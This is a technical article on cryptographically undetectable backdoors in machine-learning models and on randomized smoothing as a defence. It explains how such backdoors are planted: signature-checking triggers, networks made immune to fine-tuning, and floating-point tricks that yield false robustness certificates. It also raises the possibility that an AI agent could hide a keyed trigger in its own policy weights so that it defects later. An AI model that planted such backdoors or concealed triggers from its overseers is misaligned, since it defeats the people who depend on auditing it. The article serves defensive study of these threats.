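# Adding noise to inputs to disable undetectable neural network backdoors

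## Hidden triggers that only a key holder can set off

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that changes the model's behaviour only on inputs that carry a particular alteration, called the trigger. Whoever trains the model can plant one. For years, detectors looked for traces that existing backdoors left in a network, and new backdoors were then designed to suppress those traces. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs backdoors that the holder of a secret key can set off and that no efficient inspection can find, provided that certain standard cryptographic problems are hard to solve. The paper also proposes a defence that doesn't rely on detection, in which the user runs the model on many noisy copies of each input and averages the answers.

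### The loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that wants a classifier to decide on loans. Each application lists the customer's name, age, income, address and the amount they want to borrow. The bank lacks the computing power or the expertise to train the classifier, so it hires an outside company called Snoogle. The bank then tests the finished classifier on a small set of applications it had held back, and it does well.

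That is decent evidence about typical applications but almost no evidence about rare inputs, and Snoogle can exploit this. It can build the classifier so that a tiny edit to any application, such as changing the last digits of the requested amount, produces an approval. It can then run an illicit "profile-cleaning" service that tells paying customers which digits to change.

To state this exactly, start from the honest case. A training algorithm, Train, takes labelled examples and returns a classifier that maps each input to −1 or +1 (refuse or approve). A backdoor consists of two algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, takes the same examples as Train and returns a classifier h together with a key, bk. The other, Activate, takes an input x and the key and returns a triggered input x′ such that

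‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h(x′) = −h(x).

The number γ caps how far the trigger may move the input, and the equation means the trigger flips the decision. Some models return a score between −1 and +1 instead of a yes or no. For those, the key holder chooses a target of −1 or +1, and the trigger must bring the score within some small β of that target. The key may include a full copy of the model, which Activate can use to choose the alteration.

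The bank does not know whether Train or Backdoor produced its classifier, so h will stand for the delivered network in either case. This network is usually called the base model.

### Distance and steepness

The cap γ requires a measure of distance. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two inputs differ. For inputs made of zeros and ones, flipping k bits moves the input a Hamming distance of k and a Euclidean distance of √k. A trigger that flips 2,048 bits of a million-bit input therefore moves it a Euclidean distance of about 45. Two random inputs of that length are about 707 apart, so the triggered input is still very close to the original by comparison.

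Networks that nobody has tampered with also have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. For an input with d coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues estimate that a naturally occurring adversarial example needs an alteration of size roughly √d. Their planted triggers need only about d^ε, where ε can be any small positive number.

The other notion worth having is the Lipschitz property, which limits how steep a function can be. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

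|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If L is 0.01, moving the input by 10 changes the output by at most 0.1. If a backdoor can push a score from −1 to +1 within a distance γ, the model's L must be at least 2/γ, so a small trigger requires the output to change sharply near the inputs it works on. The ground truth f*, the function the model was meant to learn, presumably has no such sharp changes. For the bank, f* is something like the real chance of repayment, and changing the last digits of the loan amount does not turn a bad risk into a good one. Averaging over noise exploits this difference between the base model and f*.

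### Undetectability and why inspection fails

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell models made by Backdoor from models made by Train. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, roughly the length of the cryptographic keys. "Cannot tell" means that the algorithm gives a particular verdict with almost the same probability in both cases, and that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The definition comes in two main strengths, depending on what the tester gets:

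- With black-box undetectability, the tester may submit inputs and read the outputs, and nothing else.
- With white-box undetectability, the tester receives the complete description of the model, including every weight, and still cannot tell.

If a backdoor is undetectable, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honest one. The bank therefore can't inspect models with a fast test that passes honest ones and flags backdoored ones, whether the test measures accuracy, looks for odd statistics in the weights or tries to reconstruct the trigger.

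The argument also applies to tests of robustness. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers that have no adversarial examples. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor relative to that algorithm, then there is a second classifier that has an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient procedure can tell the two apart. So the bank cannot establish that the base model is robust by examining it.

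The black-box version of the guarantee works for any model, but the white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which are very different from the networks people deploy. Later work has narrowed this gap without closing it. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers and proved that finding them is as hard as a well-studied statistical problem. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the clean one whose weights carry added random noise, and not with the clean network itself. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that for a class of deep networks,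 even a tester with unlimited computing power has almost no advantage in detecting the backdoor. Their backdoor does the reverse of Snoogle's, because it lets the key holder find inputs that are far apart but get nearly the same output.

### Signatures, and who can copy a trigger

The black-box construction relies on digital signatures, which let a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. A signature scheme has three parts. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a public verification key. Signing uses the secret key to turn a message into a signature, which is a string of bits. Verification uses the public key to accept or reject a purported signature on a message. For the scheme to be secure, someone who has collected valid signatures on many messages of their choice must still be unable to produce a valid signature on a new message in any feasible time. Such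 schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

A valid message-signature pair is easy to recognize but infeasible to find without the secret key. Snoogle can build the verification step into the classifier, keep the signing key as its backdoor key, and use a signature written into part of the application as the trigger. A tester without the key will never find a valid signature, so they will see only answers that the original model would have given. But as Eggen and colleagues note, anyone who reads the weights can easily discover the verification step.

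One of Snoogle's customers might compare the original application with the cleaned one and try to work out how to clean other applications without Snoogle. A backdoor is non-replicable if this does not work. The formal definition compares an attacker who has the model and can request triggered versions of any number of inputs with an attacker who has only the model. The first must be at most negligibly better than the second at producing a new adversarial pair. The comparison is needed because the model may have natural adversarial examples that anyone could find.

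Someone who sees triggered inputs for the signature backdoor still cannot make new ones, because that would require forging a signature. The white-box backdoor for random Fourier features (a one-layer network with random weights and cosine units) lacks this protection. Its trigger adds the same vector to every input, so anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can work out the key. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that an attacker without the key can efficiently outdo the key holder on this backdoor, so undetectability alone does not guarantee that the key gives its holder an advantage.

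### Two remedies that fall short

If the bank cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the model, it might try to check how the model was trained. In verified training, the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Such a proof would not rule out the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the provider plants them by following the algorithm faithfully and tampering only with its random numbers. The proof therefore has to cover the randomness as well. The bank could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly.

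Computing time is another obstacle, though a shrinking one. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier proof system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per training step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a much faster method in which the trainer logs a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and the system replays a random sample of the updates. On a language model with two billion parameters, this made training at most 1.19 times slower. But the verifier has to hold the network's complete initial state, and unless the verifier also generated that state, the audit does not rule out tampering with the randomness used to create it.

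All of this assumes that the bank and Snoogle have agreed on an algorithm. If the bank hired Snoogle for its expertise, there may be no agreed algorithm to verify, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. Alam and Saalmann (2026) also point out in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that a proof of honest computation doesn't rule out manipulated training data.

The bank could also try to scramble the backdoor after delivery by training the network a little further on its own data. The standard method is gradient descent, which computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight and moves each weight accordingly. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if this computation returns zero for every weight, so that gradient descent never moves anything. They show how to make any network persistent:

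1. Place three copies of the network side by side, all reading the same input.
2. Add one output unit that takes the majority vote of the copies.

Changing any single weight in a copy can alter at most that copy's vote, and the other two copies outvote it. Small changes to the voting unit's weights do not alter the majority either. The derivative with respect to every weight is therefore zero, whatever measure of error the bank uses.

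A bank that tried to fine-tune such a network would surely notice that the weights did not change. The signature backdoor is harder to notice. Its verification part rejects every input that the bank can produce, so in most natural designs the derivatives vanish only in that part, and the rest of the network trains normally. In 2022, it was an open question whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training. When Choudhary and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some configurations but not in others, and they judge fine-tuning unreliable as a defence on its own.

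### What the defender still controls

The bank's one remaining advantage is that it runs the model. A trigger can only act by reaching the model as part of an input, and the bank can alter an application before the model processes it. The bank can also query the model several times and combine the answers. Alam and Saalmann compare this to washing one's hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, formalize the idea and observe that its success depends on properties of the ground truth, not of the model. This helps the defender, because the attacker chose the model but not the ground truth.

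A similar problem arises among agents that want to make binding promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when the other parties believe that the agent will follow through. An agent can gain credibility by revealing the program that will choose its actions, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) argues that one-shot games often allow enough mutual transparency for this. If the agent's policy (its rule for turning observations into actions) is a neural network, revealing the program means handing over the weights. With small networks and no hidden key, the recipient can learn a lot from them. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a language model the 1,218 weights of networks that play a repeated game, and the model recovered the network's complete decision rule in 62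 of 66 replies. But an agent that trained its own policy could plant a keyed trigger, hand over weights that pass every efficient inspection, and keep the key. Some unusual run of observations, which the agent or an accomplice can arrange, would then switch the policy from cooperating to defecting. The white-box proofs mostly concern classifiers, so this attack is not established for policy networks, but it is a possibility to guard against.

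Both settings share a threat model. The trainer controls everything before delivery, including the architecture, data, training procedure, random numbers and final weights. The trainer may also know which defence the defender will use and how much noise it adds, but cannot change the model after delivery. The defender holds the model, assumes nothing about it and controls how it runs. The defender also draws fresh noise in private and has enough clean examples to measure accuracy. Anyone may send inputs, including the key holder and the key holder's customers. For the bank, the senders are applicants; for a policy network, they are whoever can influence what the agent observes. A sender chooses the entire input but must do so before the defender draws the noise.

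Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use a game to study whether a defender can recognize a triggered input when it arrives. The attacker picks a function f from some class, and an input is then drawn at random to serve as the trigger. Next the attacker picks a second function g from the class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or g with the trigger, and has to say which. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

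With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is small compared with one over the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of functions is. The defender learns many functions, each from a small sample of the delivered model's answers, and takes their majority vote on the suspicious input. A small sample seldom contains a point where g differs from f, so the vote tends to match f's answer, and a mismatch with the delivered model's answer exposes the trigger. The same strategy runs in polynomial time for any efficiently learnable class.

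Assuming one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient defender can detect triggered inputs for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so there is no general-purpose efficient detector for them either. An efficient defender also cannot always recover the clean model's output, because it could then detect triggers by comparing that output with the delivered model's. A defence that works one input at a time therefore needs some further assumption. Averaging over noise assumes that the triggered input lies close to an ordinary one and that the ground truth changes little over the distance between them.

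## How averaging over noisy copies limits a trigger

The defender chooses a noise level σ and a number of copies k in advance, and then treats every incoming input x the same way:

1. Draw k noise vectors t₁, …, tₖ. Each coordinate of each vector is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base model h on each noisy copy x + tᵢ.
3. Report the average of the k outputs.

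Goldwasser and colleagues require outputs between −1 and +1, which the defender can enforce by clipping. A yes-or-no classifier also meets this requirement if yes counts as +1 and no as −1, and averaging its answers gives a score. If the base model approves 90% of the noisy copies of a loan application and refuses 10%, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

As k grows, the average settles on the smoothed model,

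h̃(x) = ∫ h(x + t) φ(t) dt, where φ(t) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖t‖² / 2σ²).

Here d is the number of input coordinates and φ is the probability density of the noise, so h̃(x) is the expected output over all possible noisy copies of x. This integral can't be computed exactly for a large network, but the average over the k samples estimates it.

The technique, randomized smoothing, is older than the work on undetectable backdoors. Researchers first used it in 2017 and 2018 as an unproved defence against adversarial examples, and proofs followed soon after. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) then applied it to backdoors and reported that the idea works in theory but the existing methods with additive noise were of limited effectiveness. Goldwasser and colleagues applied it to base models supplied by an adversary.

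### A bound for every base model

Their theorem on smoothing has two halves. The half on accuracy needs assumptions about the ground truth. The half on robustness needs none. For any two inputs x and y,

|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · ‖x − y‖.

The constant e√2 is about 3.84. The bound holds for every function h with outputs in [−1, 1], even if its trainer was malicious. A defender can therefore smooth a suspect model, rely on the bound, and then measure the smoothed model's accuracy on clean examples.

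No assumption about h is necessary, because the argument depends on how much the noisy copies of x and of the triggered input x′ overlap. The copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the copies of x′ form a cloud centred on x′. If x and x′ are close together compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost everywhere. At any point in the overlap, the base model gives the same output whichever input the point came from. Even if the trainer has built a trigger mechanism into the weights, that mechanism receives nearly the same mixture of inputs for x and x′.

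The proof measures the overlap with the total variation distance, which is the share of one cloud that the other does not cover. As Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note, this equals half the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities. Substituting s = x + t in the definition of h̃ gives

h̃(x) − h̃(y) = ∫ h(s) · [φ(s − x) − φ(s − y)] ds.

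Since |h(s)| is at most 1, the size of the right-hand side is at most ∫ |φ(s − x) − φ(s − y)| ds, which is twice the total variation distance.

That leaves the distance itself. The two clouds have the same shape and differ only along the line through x and y, so the problem reduces to two bell curves of width σ whose centres lie r = ‖x − y‖ apart. The curves cross halfway between the centres. On its own side of the crossing, the first curve exceeds the second by a total area of 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Doubling this gives

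|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 4Φ(r/2σ) − 2 ≤ √(2/π) · r/σ ≈ 0.80 · r/σ.

The last inequality holds because the middle expression starts at zero with slope √(2/π)/σ and never gets steeper. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) contains the same slope in a lemma about nearby Gaussians with σ = 1, whose total variation distance is about r/√(2π). *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Li and colleagues, 2019) derives √(2/π) differently, by differentiating the integral and using only |h| ≤ 1.

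The constant cannot be made smaller. If a base model returns −1 on x's side of the plane halfway between x and y, and +1 on the other side, its smoothed outputs at x and y differ by exactly 4Φ(r/2σ) − 2.

| Trigger size | Overlap of the two clouds | Largest possible change in the output | Bound with the constant e√2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1σ | 96% | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| 0.5σ | 80% | 0.39 | 1.92 |
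| σ | 62% | 0.77 | no information |
| 2σ | 32% | 1.37 | no information |

Outputs in [−1, 1] can differ by at most 2, so the bound with constant e√2 gives no guarantee once the trigger is larger than about 0.52σ. The sharper constant makes every guaranteed distance 4.8 times as large. For binary inputs, where the distance is the square root of the number of flipped bits, the sharper bound therefore covers about 23 times as many flips.

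The table also shows that the change is guaranteed to be small only when the trigger is several times smaller than σ. At a distance just under σ, the worst base model still produces a change of almost 0.77, so the paper's informal summary of the theorem, which says the change is very small whenever two inputs are closer than σ, needs qualification. The bound puts no useful limit on the effect of a trigger much larger than the noise.

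"Larger than the noise" here means larger than σ. Only the component of the noise along the line from x to x′ blurs the difference between them, and that component has standard deviation σ whatever the dimension. The whole noise vector is much longer, with a length of about σ√d in d dimensions. With a million coordinates and σ = 1, it is about 1,000 long, but the bound gives no protection against a trigger of size 10.

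All these figures describe the worst possible base model, and a particular keyed trigger may do less well against the noise than the bound allows. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built a working version of one of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors but left testing it against smoothing for later. That test would add smoothing to the backdoored model and measure how often the real key still flips the answer.

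### An error in the published proof

The proof that Goldwasser and colleagues give for the robustness half contains a step that fails. They bound the difference between the two densities point by point. Write u = s − x and v = x − y, so that the densities to compare are φ(u) and φ(u + v). The proof asserts that

−‖v‖² ≤ ‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² ≤ ‖v‖².

Expanding the square gives ‖u + v‖² − ‖u‖² = ‖v‖² + 2⟨u, v⟩, where ⟨u, v⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. The asserted inequality leaves out the cross term 2⟨u, v⟩. In one dimension, with u = 3 and v = 1, the middle expression is 16 − 9 = 7, which exceeds the claimed upper limit of 1.

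The next line of the proof is also false, so the error is more than a missing justification. That line bounds the integral of the absolute difference by exp(r²/2σ²) − 1. At r = 0.1σ the bound is 0.005, but the integral is 0.080. For small r the bound shrinks like r². If it held, changes in a smoothed model's output would also shrink with the square of the distance between inputs, so every smoothed model would have zero slope everywhere and be constant.

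The lemma itself still holds, since the overlap argument proves it with a constant almost five times smaller.

Goldwasser and colleagues also make a smaller mistake at the edge of the data. For the accuracy half of their argument, they assume that inputs are spread evenly over some region U, and for simplicity they set both h and h̃ to 0 outside it. This breaks the robustness bound at the border of U. Suppose h is +1 throughout U. Just inside a flat stretch of border, about half of the noisy copies land outside U, so h̃ is about 0.5, but just outside the border it drops to 0. The robustness argument never uses the rule that h̃ is 0 outside U, so the defender should drop that rule and average everywhere.

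### Conditions on how the model runs

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) attaches two conditions to "any base model". First, the model must keep no memory between queries. The paper's example is a model that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 afterwards, so any statistic computed from the early calls can be worthless for the later ones. A defender can meet this condition by running the network from the same fixed state on every copy.

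The second is exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and the rounding leaves traces of the value a noisy copy came from, which a malicious trainer could exploit. To test whether a number z could have come from adding noise to a particular value a, a model can compute (z − a) + a and check whether the result equals z exactly. Noisy copies of a almost always pass this test, but noisy copies of other values often fail.

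Voráček and Hein used the test as a base model with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. Noisy copies of 0 passed only 46% of the time. From 100,000 samples around a, the standard calculation wrongly certified that the majority answer stays the same within a distance of 1.26, although it is different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The effect is much larger with more coordinates. Voráček and Hein applied the test to all 3,072 numbers of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with σ = 1. Raising 512 of the numbers by 1/255 each moved the image by less than 0.09, but the share of noisy copies that passed fell from nearly 1 to at most 0.2. In exact arithmetic, a move that small would change the share by less than 0.04. An ordinary network of linear layers and rectifier units can carry out the test, and Voráček and Hein point out that a dishonest company could use it to obtain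 false certificates on a known test set.

The remedy is to round the noisy copy to a coarse grid before the model receives it, and to draw the rounded noise directly from uniform random integers, so that no uncontrolled rounding remains. In the first example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

For images, the repair adds almost no time if the defender reuses one batch of noise for the whole data set. It takes 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 for the standard method. Using new noise for every image raises the time to 31.70 seconds, and on the larger ImageNet photographs it raises the time from 8.65 seconds to 129. A defender who faces a key holder should plan for the longer times, because a sender who learned the reused noise could tailor an input to it.

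### How many queries the average takes

The robustness bound concerns the integral h̃, but the defender only has an average of k samples. Goldwasser and colleagues control the gap with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value. For outputs in [−1, 1], the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−ε²k/2). To keep that probability below δ, the defender needs

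k ≥ 2·ln(2/δ) / ε².

At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), a precision of 0.1 takes about 1,060 queries and a precision of 0.01 about 106,000. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as constant time, in the sense that the number of queries does not depend on the dimension of the input or the size of the network, but the constant is large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, needed 110 seconds to run 100,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet photograph through a standard image network. At that speed, the defender needs about two minutes per decision for a precision of 0.01.

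Making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many queries. Reducing the failure probability takes far fewer, and at precision 0.1, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of queries from 1,060 to about 2,900. The increase is probably worthwhile when the sender can submit many applications and wait for an estimate to fail. Because the estimates at x and x′ can each be off by ε, the reported scores may differ by up to 2ε more than the robustness bound allows.

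The inequality also requires the noise to be independent of the input, so the sender must commit to an input before the defender draws the noise.

### The certificate for class labels

Cohen and colleagues smooth a classifier by voting. Their smoothed classifier returns whichever class the base model assigns most often to noisy copies of x. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. They prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same class at every input within a distance

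R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With only two classes this becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). If the base model gives the same answer on 90% of the noisy copies, the certified radius is 1.28σ.

The proof for two classes allows for a malicious base model, because it assumes only that the model returns class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. For a given shift δ, the worst case is the function with this property that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, this function splits the space along a plane perpendicular to δ, with A on the side that the shift moves away from. Even this function returns A on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the shifted copies, which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).

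The argument already covers malicious base models, so the certificate holds for Snoogle's network as well as for an honest one. The worst function also shows that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

The defender has to estimate p_A by sampling, which limits the radius they can certify in practice. If all noisy copies return the same class, the defender can certify, at 99% confidence, a radius of about 2.6σ with 1,060 copies and about 3.9σ with 106,000.

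Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. Cohen and colleagues made an ImageNet prediction from 100 noisy copies in 0.15 seconds. Their procedure gives no answer when the two leading classes are too close to separate statistically, which happened on 12% of photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

### Why Goldwasser and colleagues average scores

Goldwasser and colleagues work with real-valued outputs even though such a certificate exists. They describe the result of Cohen and colleagues as relying on a strong property of the base model, that it classifies most points near x correctly. The smoothed classifier does need this property to be right, but the certificate does not depend on it, because the defender measures p_A. If the base model behaves erratically near x, the measured radius is small or zero.

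They also argue that most inputs will fail the condition, because most have a natural adversarial example nearby. This argument is loose, because the base model can be right at nearly all points near x even if one of them is an adversarial example.

A better reason is that they want one guarantee that covers every input, and no classifier can offer that. Any classifier that outputs both labels has a boundary between them, and an arbitrarily small move can change the label of an input next to it. A score can cross from −0.01 to +0.01 without violating any limit on steepness. The bound of 0.80/σ for scores therefore applies everywhere, and the defender knows it in advance, whereas the certificate for labels requires new measurements at each x.

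Goldwasser and colleagues present bounded outputs as an advantage over earlier work because they require no assumptions about h. That earlier work includes *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), whose setting they describe as unbounded. But *Detection as Regression* also states a bound for averaged outputs in any interval [l, u], and that bound holds for every base model too. The 2022 theorem therefore adds little on robustness. Its accuracy half is new, and it places conditions on the ground truth rather than on the model.

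The version of Chiang and colleagues is in fact sharper at the ends of the range. For outputs in [−1, 1], let p = (h̃(x) + 1)/2. After a move of size r, the smoothed output is at most

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) − 1,

and the matching lower limit has a minus sign in front of r/σ. Suppose an application scores −0.98 and a trigger of size 0.5σ acts on it. The general slope bound would allow the score to rise to about −0.58, but this formula caps it at −0.93. A base model that refuses practically every noisy copy of an application has little left over with which to approve the noisy copies of a close neighbour.

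Averaging works badly when the range of outputs is wide, because the bound grows with u − l. If the bank's model predicted a repayment in dollars, a malicious trainer could shift the average by making the model return an enormous sum on a small fraction of inputs. For such cases, Chiang and colleagues take the median of the outputs instead. Moving x by a distance r can shift the smoothed median no further than certain percentiles of the outputs already measured on noisy copies of x. For r = 0.5σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, regardless of the range.

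### Turning the score back into a decision

The bank still has to approve or refuse. The obvious rule is to approve when the averaged score is positive, which brings the boundary back. The farther the score is from zero, the larger the trigger the decision can withstand.

The slope bound means that a score of size m cannot reach zero until the input has moved at least m·σ·√(π/2), or about 1.25·m·σ. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) gives the same formula for σ = 1, R = √(π/2)·(p_A − p_B), where p_A − p_B is the score when there are two classes. The radius from Cohen and colleagues is always at least as large as this distance, and much larger when nearly all the noisy copies agree.

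| Score (sign ignored) | Share of copies that agree | Safe distance, constant e√2 | Safe distance, constant √(2/π) | Radius of Cohen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 51% | 0.005σ | 0.025σ | 0.025σ |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.05σ | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.13σ | 0.63σ | 0.67σ |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.21σ | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.98 | 99% | 0.25σ | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |

An applicant whose score is −0.02 needs only a tiny trigger to get the loan, even though the smoothed model satisfies the robustness bound. Such an applicant may not need Snoogle, since any small change in the right direction would work.

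The bank can protect itself by approving applications with estimated scores of +0.5 or more, refusing those at −0.5 or less, and sending the rest to a loan officer. If its estimates are accurate to 0.1, which takes about 1,060 queries per application, a trigger that turns a refusal into an approval must raise the true score from −0.4 or below to +0.4 or above. The formula of Chiang and colleagues gives a minimum trigger size of 1.05σ for this change. If the bank instead sends only scores between −0.1 and +0.1 to the officer and makes its estimates accurate to 0.05, the officer reads fewer applications, but a trigger of 0.13σ could be enough, and each estimate takes about 4,240 queries.

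A smaller trigger can still push a refused application into the middle band. Cohen and colleagues note the same weakness in their own procedure, which an attacker can force to decline to answer. The bank's officer then has extra work, but the customer still does not get an automatic approval.

These guarantees limit how much the answer changes between neighbouring inputs, but they don't ensure that the answer is correct. In their 2024 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them, Goldwasser and colleagues use this to argue that smoothing is not an effective defence against a malicious trainer. Their example is a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a company with a secret list of favoured taxpayers. The company can train the model to return "no fraud" at every point in a wide neighbourhood of each favoured filing. Ordinary filings fall in these neighbourhoods so rarely that the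 model's measured accuracy barely changes. The model then returns "no fraud" for nearly all noisy copies of a favoured filing, so the smoothed model clears the filing with a large certified radius. The company needs no trigger, but it must know in advance roughly what the favoured filings will contain.

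## What the noise costs in accuracy

More noise protects against larger triggers, but it also makes the averaged answers less accurate. The second half of the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues limits this loss. They measure a model's error by ℓ₁(h, f*), the average of |h(x) − f*(x)| over ordinary inputs, where f* is the ground truth. Their bound is

ℓ₁(h̃, f*) ≤ ℓ₁(h, f*) + 2Lσ√d.

Smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the ground truth and d is the number of input coordinates. Answering 0 to every input gives an error of at most 1, so the bound is only useful when 2Lσ√d is well below 1.

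Unlike the robustness half, the accuracy half needs assumptions. The ground truth must be L-Lipschitz, and ordinary inputs must be uniformly distributed over some region U with positive, finite volume. For simplicity, Goldwasser and colleagues also set h and f* to 0 outside U.

### Where the √d comes from

The proof takes an input x and a noisy copy y = x + t, and goes as follows:

1. The error of the smoothed model at x is at most the average of |h(y) − f*(x)| over the noise, because an average of differences is never larger than the average of their sizes.
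2. By the triangle inequality, |h(y) − f*(x)| ≤ |h(y) − f*(y)| + |f*(y) − f*(x)|.
3. The first term is the base model's own error at the noisy copy. Since inputs lie evenly over U, the noisy copies are nowhere denser than the inputs themselves, and this term averages to at most ℓ₁(h, f*).
4. The second term is at most L‖t‖. The squared length of t is a sum of d squares that average σ² each, so the average length of t is at most σ√d. The factor 2 comes from the way the proof counts pairs of points at the border of U.

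The √d is there because the defender doesn't know the trigger's direction and so has to add the same amount of noise in all d directions. Only the noise along the trigger's direction blurs the trigger.

The bound also assumes that the true function f* changes at its steepest rate along the entire noise vector, which is often far too pessimistic. If f* is linear, the noisy copies that score too high cancel those that score too low, so smoothing leaves f* unchanged. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a linear two-class classifier changes none of its decisions.

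### The worked example

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a base model of error ε, a ground truth with L = d^(−3/4), and noise of σ = ε·d^(1/4). The added error is

2 · d^(−3/4) · ε·d^(1/4) · d^(1/2) = 2ε,

so the smoothed model's error is at most 3ε. On the robustness side, the output changes by at most 1/4 as long as the input moves no further than ε·d^(1/4)/(4√2·e), or about ε·d^(1/4)/15.4. For binary inputs they conclude that an attacker must flip on the order of √d bits to affect the output drastically.

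The hidden constant is very small. With a million bits and ε = 0.1, σ is about 3.2 and the guaranteed distance is 0.21, less than the distance of 1 that flipping a single bit moves the input.

The assumption on the truth, f*, is also much stronger than it looks. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as requiring that the truth not change drastically when fewer than d^(3/4) bits flip. But flipping all d bits moves the input a Euclidean distance of √d, so f* can change by at most L√d = d^(−1/4) over the entire set of binary inputs, which is 0.03 for a million bits. For the guarantee to cover even one flipped bit, ε must be at least 15.4·d^(−1/4), so the truth varies by less than a fifteenth of ε. A constant answer would therefore have a smaller error than the 3ε that the theorem guarantees. This remains true with the sharper robustness constant, √(2/π), which lets the truth vary by just under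 a third of ε.

So the example is informative only when the coordinates span a range much wider than 0 to 1. For binary inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues remark that one can prove a similar theorem using random bit flips instead of Gaussian noise and Hamming distance instead of Euclidean distance.

### What happens at the border of the data

The convention that everything is 0 outside U is a problem here too. Step 4 applies the Lipschitz bound to pairs of points on opposite sides of U's border, but a true function that drops to 0 at the border is not Lipschitz there.

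Suppose f* is 1 throughout U and the base model matches it exactly. Then L and the base model's error are both 0, so the theorem implies that the smoothed model has no error. Now let U contain all lists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, the format of a CIFAR-10 image, and let σ be 0.001. The noise pushes each number out of its range with probability about 0.0008, so only about 9% of noisy copies stay in U. The other 91% score 0, and the smoothed model returns about 0.09 on average where it should return 1.

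The published proof does work if the truth fades to 0 at the border without ever getting steeper than L. It is also easy to state a version that doesn't need the convention. Let q be the share of noisy copies that leave U. A copy that stays inside obeys steps 2 to 4, and a copy that leaves is wrong by at most 2, so

ℓ₁(h̃, f*) ≤ ℓ₁(h, f*) + Lσ√d + 2q

for every base model with outputs in [−1, 1]. A malicious trainer can make the last term as bad as it looks by returning −1 everywhere outside U. In the example above, the smoothed model's average error would then be about 1.83.

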